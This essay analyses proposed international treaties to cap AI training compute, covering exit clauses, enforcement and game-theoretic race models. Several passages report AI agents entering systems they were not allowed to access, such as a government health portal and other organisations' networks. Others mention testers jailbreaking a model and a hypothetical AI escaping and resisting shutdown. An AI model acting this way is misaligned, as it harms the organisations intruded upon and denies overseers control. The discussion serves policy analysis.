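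Withdrawal clauses let one state leave an agreement when it changes its mind. Finke is more interested in how all the parties could relax an agreement once it has achieved its aim. None of the treaties he surveyed sets conditions for doing so.

He imagines an agreement, similar to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal, that limits the compute anyone may use to train a model. The NATO countries and China have signed it, some countries with weaker AI industries have not, and members cannot switch off each other's chips. The parties raise the limit in steps when they meet certain conditions. Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, in this order of importance:

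1. Accuracy: the condition reflects the real danger, even if companies or campaigners try to manipulate it.
2. Sovereignty: governments keep enough freedom to change their minds.
3. Verifiability: everyone can tell whether the parties have met the condition.
4. Precedent: earlier treaties have used something like it successfully.

The order depends on his assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If they fear it less, he expects sovereignty, verifiability and precedent to matter more to them.

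| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
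| Conditions that the parties write later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

An agreement with no condition for relaxing it could continue long after the danger has passed. A fixed end date is simple, but developers who expect the agreement to end could spend its last year preparing to race, as Japan's navy did. They would also know when to lobby for its end.

A period without incidents is weak evidence that larger models would be safe. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose. Finke rates this condition high on verifiability, which seems generous. OpenAI took at least six weeks to discover that its agent had entered the Australian Medicare portal, so a year without reported incidents might mean that nobody had checked.

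A global AI project could end the race between companies, but governments would have to create an institution that might become more powerful than any one of them. If the agreement allowed the limits to change only after a particular country joined the project, that country could keep them in place by staying out.

Preparedness is the only condition that Finke rates high on accuracy. It includes research on making AI safe and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks or mass unemployment. A council of experts could decide when there had been enough progress. Finke discusses three kinds of evidence the council might ask for:

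- a mathematical proof that a capable AI meets safety requirements;
- a capable AI that testers cannot trick into producing harmful output;
- a complete explanation of a capable AI's outputs in terms people can understand.

He doesn't recommend any of these yet, and the second shows why. In one experiment, paid testers attacked a system for 3,000 hours, and no single tester got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If governments had raised the limit after the first test, they would have acted too early.

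Finke therefore prefers to let the parties write the conditions for relaxing the limits later. His model is the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which left limits on ozone-depleting substances to the later Montreal Protocol. An AI agreement would instead impose limits immediately and settle later how to relax them.

His agreement would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society, and these would need the parties' approval. If the parties had not agreed by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could leave early after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

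This is a sensible answer to not knowing what "safe enough" means, but it favors governments that want no limits, because they only have to keep rejecting the proposed conditions and refuse an extension. Finke suggests letting a smaller group of parties approve the conditions if unanimity seems unlikely. Making the two-year extension automatic unless a majority voted against it would also help.

Five years is also a long time for a fixed compute limit. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, as in the earlier illustration, after five years a developer could use the same compute to build models that would have needed 32 times as much at the start. Finke accepts that such a limit would slow AI development but not stop it.

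### Where the four months come from

Finke bases his notice period on how long it takes to build a data centre. He imagines that a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, gets enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre to house them. He wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead.

He assumes that a run at the limit needs about as much compute as one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run today. According to figures he cites from the research organisation Epoch AI, the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but developers have finished one frontier facility in about four. He uses the shorter time. The longer one would have given him the same 12 months' notice as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

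Suppose the outsider starts building on 1 January and finishes on 1 May. A member that gives four months' notice on 1 January can also leave on 1 May. If the member doesn't discover the construction until 1 March, it can leave on 1 July, two months after the outsider can start training. With 12 months' notice, it would have to wait until the following March. Finke acknowledges that members might not need such a short notice period if they could monitor or prevent the outsider's purchases of chips.

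Four months' notice is fairly short for a treaty. According to Finke, it falls at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examines, so roughly seven in ten require longer notice. But those agreements cover many subjects, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much notice an AI agreement needs.

Finke's calculation also leaves out the danger from the leaving member, which already has data centres. With 50,000 Nvidia H100s running at half their peak speed, it could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations less than five days after its notice ran out. The remaining members would need to prepare before then. Four months might be enough for them to arrange sanctions or restart their own projects, but probably not to build new data centres. No single notice period works well both for a member that fears an outsider and wants to leave quickly,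 and for members that fear the one leaving and need time to prepare.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, but that treaty allowed withdrawal after a minimum period, and Japan ended it as soon as it could. The treaty is therefore better evidence for a long minimum term than for prohibiting withdrawal.

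### Giving up the chips before leaving

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that would be much harder to leave and would have no end date. A party could withdraw only by citing extraordinary events and giving 12 months' notice. During those months, it would have to show that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. It would hand over its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable, under the other members' supervision.

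This would solve the problem of a departing member that already has the chips. The proposal says that no precedent was readily found, and governments will probably resist it. A government would most likely leave because a rival seems to be cheating or an outsider is catching up, which is when it would least want to destroy its own computing power. It would be tempted to suspend the treaty or cheat secretly instead of leaving openly.

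The draft also says that a former member would remain subject to "Protective Actions", which range from sanctions and cyber sabotage to military strikes as a last resort. It cites the UN sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for acting against a former member. But the United States and China could veto similar sanctions against themselves. Article 34 of the Vienna Convention also prevents a treaty from imposing duties on a non-member state without its consent, so members would need another legal basis for an attack, such as self-defence.

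Parties that want more protection could install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's chips, or they could keep important data centres in third countries. These measures would work faster than a legal process, but each government would have to trust that its rival wouldn't use them during an unrelated crisis.

A milder option is to let some duties continue after exit. Under the Energy Charter Treaty, Huikuri writes, existing investments keep their protection for 20 years after a country leaves. An AI agreement could similarly require a former member to keep inspectors' findings secret and continue reporting escaped agents. A government leaving to build more powerful models might still accept these duties, because they would not slow it down.

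### Who can take the United States out

The US Constitution describes how to make a treaty but not how to end one. In December 1978, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued to stop President Carter from ending a defence treaty with Taiwan. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who had the power to end a treaty. When President George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without asking Congress, 32 members of the House sued him, and a court dismissed that case too. In practice, a president can therefore withdraw alone from a treaty that needed 67 senators to approve it.

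An agreement that a president enters alone is even less secure. The United States joined the Paris Agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump, all without a Senate vote on the agreement.

Congress has tried to limit this power. A 2023 law forbids the president to leave NATO without the consent of two thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress, but no court has tested it. An earlier law required the administration to warn Congress 120 days before giving notice that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over members' territory. In 2020, the Trump administration gave notice without waiting the 120 days.

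Some other countries have firmer rules on withdrawal. Helfer discusses 39 whose constitutions require the legislature's approval for leaving some or all treaties. In 2017, a South African court ruled that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's consent, and the government cancelled its notice of withdrawal. China's constitution gives the decision to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, but that body is unlikely to oppose the Communist Party's leaders.

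Foreign governments cannot rely on a country's domestic rules about who may withdraw it from a treaty. Under Article 67 of the Vienna Convention, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign a notice of withdrawal without further proof of authority. An AI treaty could ask each party to confirm that it has followed its own constitutional procedure, but a president who claims the power to withdraw on their own authority would give that confirmation.

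Domestic law may offer better protection. If Congress passed a law requiring American developers to secure their models and report incidents, those duties would continue after a president withdrew from the treaty, unless Congress repealed the law or had made it depend on membership. The president could enforce the law weakly, and foreign inspectors would lose their right to enter. But the next president could rejoin without rebuilding the system from scratch.

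## Competition, defection and enforcement

A government that regrets joining an AI agreement can cheat instead of withdrawing. It is more likely to cheat if it expects a large reward from winning the AI race and little punishment if the other parties find out.

### Two ways to see the race

People who expect governments to cheat usually describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat, even though both would be better off if they both complied. Others think the race is closer to a stag hunt, where hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. Each hunter would rather help catch the stag, but only if he trusts the others to stay.

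The table gives illustrative payoffs to one of two governments in an agreement.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 3 | 3 |
| It cheats and the other complies | 5 | 2 |
| Both cheat | 1 | 1 |
| It complies and the other cheats | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual cheating is stable. In the stag hunt, mutual compliance is also stable, because a government that expects the other to comply has no reason to cheat. But a government that expects the other to cheat will cheat too, since its payoff is then 1 instead of 0. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the governments trust each other to comply.

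The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ only in the reward for cheating alone, which here depends on what a government believes about AI. If it thinks a secret lead would bring great power at little risk, the reward is high. If it thinks racing could end in a loss of control that would hurt both sides equally, the reward may be lower than the payoff from complying. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt for this reason.

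Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give formulas for when each game arises. Two countries each choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of losing control of the AI. The main variable is how bad a loss of control would be, compared with how good it would be to win safely. For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give these results:

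| Cost of losing control, as a multiple of the value of a safe win | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Prisoner's dilemma, and both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Stag hunt |
| Above 8.9 | Each pauses whatever the other does |

If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the limits fall to 0.8 and 5.9. A treaty that promised the loser a share of the benefits could therefore make a pause easier to sustain. If one country is far ahead, a fourth result is also possible, in which the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some behavioural support for this, since participants who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development.

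The 15% risk is a guess based on surveys, and the calculation assumes that both governments see the danger the same way. If one thinks losing control would be as bad as a safe win would be good, and the other thinks it would be five times as bad, the first will race and the second will then race too. An agreement therefore depends on persuading the less worried government.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes. This evidence is mixed, since it includes President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in 2025.

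*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result for two companies that can change speed at any time. Of the two main strategies, racing and restraint, only racing is stable when the danger is low, both are stable when it is moderate, and only restraint is stable when it is high. Fudenberg and Koh think this might also apply to the United States and China.

### When compliance pays

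*The Manhattan Trap* argues that no realistic commitment between states can change the relative payoffs when survival is at stake. That would make a treaty useless in a prisoner's dilemma. But governments in an agreement choose repeatedly whether to comply, and one that cheats now may lose the benefits of cooperation later.

Suppose each government gets R per period while both comply. A cheater gets T per period for k periods, until the other side detects the cheating. The agreement collapses, and both get P per period from then on. The discount factor d is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next period. It is lower for an impatient government, or one that thinks someone may soon win the race.

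1. Complying forever is worth R + dR + d²R + …, which equals R / (1 − d).
2. Cheating is worth T for k periods and P afterwards, which equals [T(1 − dᵏ) + P × dᵏ] / (1 − d).
3. Complying is worth at least as much as cheating if R ≥ T − dᵏ(T − P). Rearranging gives dᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above, T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, so dᵏ must be at least 0.5. If d is 0.95, detection within 13 periods is enough, because 0.95¹³ is about 0.51 and 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.49. If d is 0.8, detection must come within 3 periods.

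Random monthly inspections would probably find chips missing from a registered data centre in time, even if the government that took them was impatient, but chips that nobody had registered might stay hidden for years.

### When cheating leaves a lasting lead

The calculation assumes that a cheater loses all its gains once the other side finds out. With AI, a cheater might keep many of them, because a developer would still know the training methods it had learned, and a stronger model can help build the next one.

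Suppose the cheater gets L per period after detection instead of P. The condition becomes dᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − L). With T at 5 and R at 3, the time available for detection shrinks quickly as L rises:

| Cheater's payoff after detection (L) | dᵏ must be at least | Latest detection if d = 0.95 | Latest detection if d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 13 periods | 3 periods |
| 2 | 0.67 | 7 periods | 1 period |
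| 3 | 1 | Never soon enough | Never soon enough |

If cheating gives a party a lasting lead that is worth at least as much to it as compliance, even detection after one period is too late to deter it. The other parties would have to stop the cheater before it gained the lead, or impose a penalty large enough to cancel the lead's value.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, because it would have less and less to copy. If the follower secretly resumed development, the leader would have to find out and respond within those 12 months.

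This response time shrinks during the pause because Gan assumes that both countries keep doubling their computing power every six months. After a year of compliance, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7. The leader would therefore need more and more monitoring, which in Gan's main example would cost more than the pause was worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

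Those dates are illustrative, and Gan acknowledges that some of the values behind them are not based on evidence. The example also treats any overtaking as decisive, although in the same scenario a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheated would still be the first to build AI better than top human experts. But the general point is sound, and it suggests that a pause on training should also limit the growth of data centres. Otherwise, the longer the agreement lasts, the faster each side could break it.

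Deterrence is also weaker protection than it sounds. At the start of Gan's pause, a 32% chance of detecting a secret advance in time is enough to remove the expected gain from cheating, but a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

### How racing reduces safety

Without an agreement, competition can make every developer less careful than it would like to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this with a simple model of n teams trying to build the first powerful AI.

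Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The number e measures hostility between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

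If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount x gains x/μ in its chance of winning, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But any win is now riskier, which costs it x/n. The gain and the cost balance when s = μ / (e × n), or at full safety if that number is above 1. With μ at 1, the chance of disaster is:

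| Teams | Hostility (e) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% |

Lower hostility helps even when the number of teams stays the same. So does a higher μ, which means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

Surprisingly, disaster can also become more likely in the model when teams know more about capabilities. With two fully hostile teams and μ at 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to take risks.

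This result is not a strong argument against inspections, because the teams in this model choose their safety level only once and cannot respond to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can respond, and finds that slower information about rivals pushes development further into danger. Restraint is harder to sustain when each company can hide its progress for a while. An agreement is closer to this second model, because its parties can react to what inspectors find. Inspectors should still avoid revealing more than they need to about how close the race is. They could confirm that a country had stayed below a training limit without reporting how good its best model was.

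### What governments and companies said in 2026

On 19 November, Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to CNA. He also told Fox News that he and Xi Jinping both wanted moderate safety regulations and would work on them together. The two statements are compatible if he wants Washington and Beijing to agree on rules directly, without an international body. That would rule out most designs for a binding agreement.

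Xi asked for more coordination. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that he had called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July. But calling for coordination commits China to little until it says which inspections it would accept. China's objection to closed groupings is easier to understand, since the American-led group on technology supply chains excludes it.

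American politics may also make a deal harder. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and Guo Shan, the economist quoted by CNA, thinks Trump now has less room to deliver what he promises. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks, according to The Straits Times. This fits Roussel and colleagues' formulas, in which a leader has less to gain from racing than a follower. American interest in talks could therefore fade if China caught up.

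AI companies face similar pressure. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer promise to pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to "pace the frontier", or slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the idea but didn't help work out the details.

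Anthropic's two positions are less contradictory than they look, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma can refuse to slow down alone and still want a rule that slows everyone. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the possible effect of such a rule in an illustrative scenario. Three competing companies take 18 months to go from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, but would take 69 months under a common rule. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan also points out that the White House accord sets no limit on speed, so each company still has the same reason to race.

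A common rule within one country can increase risk abroad. In his work on international agreements, Gan finds that some domestic limits reduce the leader's own risk of catastrophe but raise the world's, because they slow the leader late in the race, when a foreign rival can draw level with a very capable model.

There are also reasons to doubt the companies' calls for government action. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics of pacing who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that technology companies had asked governments to act together on AI safety but had "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discussed AI. The companies would be more convincing if they named the limits they would accept and supported laws to impose them.

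### Punishing a violation

Penalties reduce the payoff a cheater keeps after detection. In the earlier example, a cheater with a lasting lead worth 3 per period could not be deterred. A penalty of 2 per period would bring its payoff back down to 1, and detection within 13 periods would again be enough to deter a patient government. But the penalty would have to last as long as the lead.

The simplest response to cheating is for the other side to resume development too. This needs no vote, but the threat has to be believable. In Gan's pause example, a government would resume because it would recover strategic benefits worth 1.2 while adding 0.8 in spending and risk. Resuming would no longer be worthwhile if the government valued its country's survival more than three times as highly as the example assumes. The governments most afraid of AI may therefore be the least able to make a believable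 threat to resume, and they would need other penalties.

The Montreal Protocol limited trade with non-members, which gave them a stronger reason to join as membership grew, because they lost more suppliers and customers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes starting in a similar way, with controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, so there are many potential outsiders. Most of them would struggle to reach the frontier without imported chips.

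This would work less well against the United States, which supplies most of the chip designs, or against China. Each time Washington tightens its controls, as it did in November, Chinese industry has another reason to replace American chips.

Parties to a treaty can suspend the rights of a member that breaks it. In 2021, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's rights to vote and hold office after investigators found that its air force had used chemical weapons. Under an AI agreement, members could suspend a violator's chip purchases or its access to their models. They should still send it incident warnings, because withholding them would endanger everyone else.

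In 1995, Russia told the other members of the Montreal Protocol that it could not stop making the banned chemicals on time. They restricted its exports and offered it money tied to its progress, and Russia ended production in 2000. This approach suits a government that is unable to comply, but it would do little to stop one that cheats to gain an advantage.

Sanctions can hurt a large part of an economy, but a large country can retaliate. In September 2025, Washington widened its export blacklist to cover the listed companies' subsidiaries. Beijing retaliated in October by tightening its grip on rare earth exports, and both governments then shelved their measures as part of a truce, according to CNA. If either country broke an AI agreement, the sanctions against it might also be shelved in a truce, and it would keep its new model.

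Beyond sanctions, some proposals rely on a threat to sabotage or destroy the data centres that a rival is using to race ahead. Doing so could remove the rival's lead. But an attack on American or Chinese soil could start a war between nuclear powers, and a government might attack because of a false alarm.

The UN Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. Doing so takes nine of its 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. If one of these five is involved in a dispute, it must abstain when the Council votes on recommendations for settling the dispute peacefully, but it can still veto sanctions against itself. In 1986, the United States vetoed a resolution that called on it to comply with an International Court of Justice judgment in favour of Nicaragua.

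The UN Security Council can act against smaller countries when the major powers agree, as it did when it imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006. That agreement may not last. In 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions.

| Tool | Against a smaller country | Against the United States or China |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming development | Little effect unless it can race | Quick, but restarts the race |
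| Trade limits | Strong while it needs imported chips | Weak against the US and weakening against China |
| Loss of access | Useful if membership brings real benefits | Limited, since both have their own models |
| Sanctions | Often painful | Likely to bring retaliation |
| Security Council | Possible if no permanent member objects | Blocked by a veto |

An agreement would work better with penalties that escalate than with one extreme penalty. If any violation ended the agreement, the victim would lose its benefits too and might prefer to ignore a small breach. The agreement could instead start with an extra inspection, then suspend chip purchases, and allow the other parties to resume development only after a serious violation.

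None of these tools could force the United States or China to comply. Each country would have to believe it was better off in the agreement, and penalties could at most make cheating a little less tempting.

### What middle powers can do

Other countries have some influence without the United States and China. They can make testing a condition of selling AI in their markets, as Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose, and some produce equipment that every advanced chip factory needs.

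A shared rule would help middle powers avoid competing for AI developers through weaker regulation. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) find that middle powers have become less keen on strict rules because they fear losing access to frontier technology. Britain promised to regulate AI but then concentrated on attracting American investment, and the EU has become more concerned with competitiveness. Each country worries that developers will move to a less strict neighbour. If they all adopted the same rule at once, a developer could avoid it only by giving up all their markets.

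A group of governments could also build services that others would want to join. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Stokel-Walker that international action might be achievable in detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. The governments could start with records from their own hospitals, banks and power companies, without needing American or Chinese ones. They would learn about attacks on their own networks, but not about dangerous behaviour inside a developer's laboratory.

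Any UN member can propose a resolution to the General Assembly. But Oweke says that the next formal chance to strengthen the UN's scientific panel and its dialogue on AI will be a review in 2027 or 2028, and that winning American support for a larger UN role would be "an extremely uphill task". Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) think it is more realistic to strengthen and coordinate existing institutions than to expect a powerful new one. Middle powers could start now by paying for more technical staff.

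A pause in AI development by the United States and China would be worth less if a company elsewhere could catch up in a couple of years. Other countries could remove this excuse for refusing a pause by agreeing in advance to limit their own development. They would be giving up a chance to lead, so they could reasonably ask for access to AI services in return.

A coalition without the two leading countries can protect its own markets and prepare for a wider agreement, but it cannot end the race.

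### Whether it will take a crisis

Kyle Chan's doubts about an arms control treaty for AI look well founded. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told CNA that time was running out to preserve the détente between Washington and Beijing. He expects more retaliation once the new Congress meets in January 2027.

Wilkinson and colleagues think the obstacles are too deep for better summits or clearer principles to remove. They think rapid progress may be possible only after an AI crisis makes inaction too damaging. This could be a financial collapse, misuse of autonomous weapons, or loss of control over an AI system. A crisis shortens the time for decisions and makes it harder for governments to block them.

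Wilkinson and colleagues cite Chernobyl, which led to new international rules on nuclear safety, and the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to stricter rules for banks and the creation of the Financial Stability Board. After the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks, governments strengthened their national cybersecurity authorities. But the response to COVID-19 was disjointed, and Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that crises do not reliably produce good rules.

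The events of 2026 partly test the crisis argument. After AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, governments issued several declarations, and the United States and China agreed on an incident channel. None of these measures set a binding limit on frontier AI. Supporters of the argument can reply that the break-ins did far less damage than Chernobyl.

A more serious objection is that the first large AI disaster might be permanent. If people lost control of a very capable system for good, they might have no chance to negotiate afterwards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues for acting before anyone trains such a system, partly because governments would otherwise have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. A crisis could also divide the governments that need to cooperate, especially if one believed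 another had caused it deliberately.

Governments can agree to act before a disaster. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in May 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol a little over two years later, before anyone could measure the harm to people. The evidence was clear and the danger was shared. AI might produce a similar warning, such as a test in which an AI system escaped and resisted attempts to shut it down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) suggests that adding shared catastrophic risks to a model of the AI race could create conditions for cooperation. But rival governments would have to believe the warning, and a company with a valuable AI system would have reasons to dispute it.

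Preparation makes sense in either case. Chatham House notes that in a crisis, governments tend to use existing mechanisms instead of creating new ones. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to draft treaties now, agree on which risks are unacceptable, and give AI security institutes formal powers to respond in an emergency. They also want private channels between officials, and ways to shut down models quickly. They warn that countries unprepared when a crisis comes will have rules imposed on them, which gives smaller states a reason to start drafting while Washington and Beijing are still unwilling to commit.
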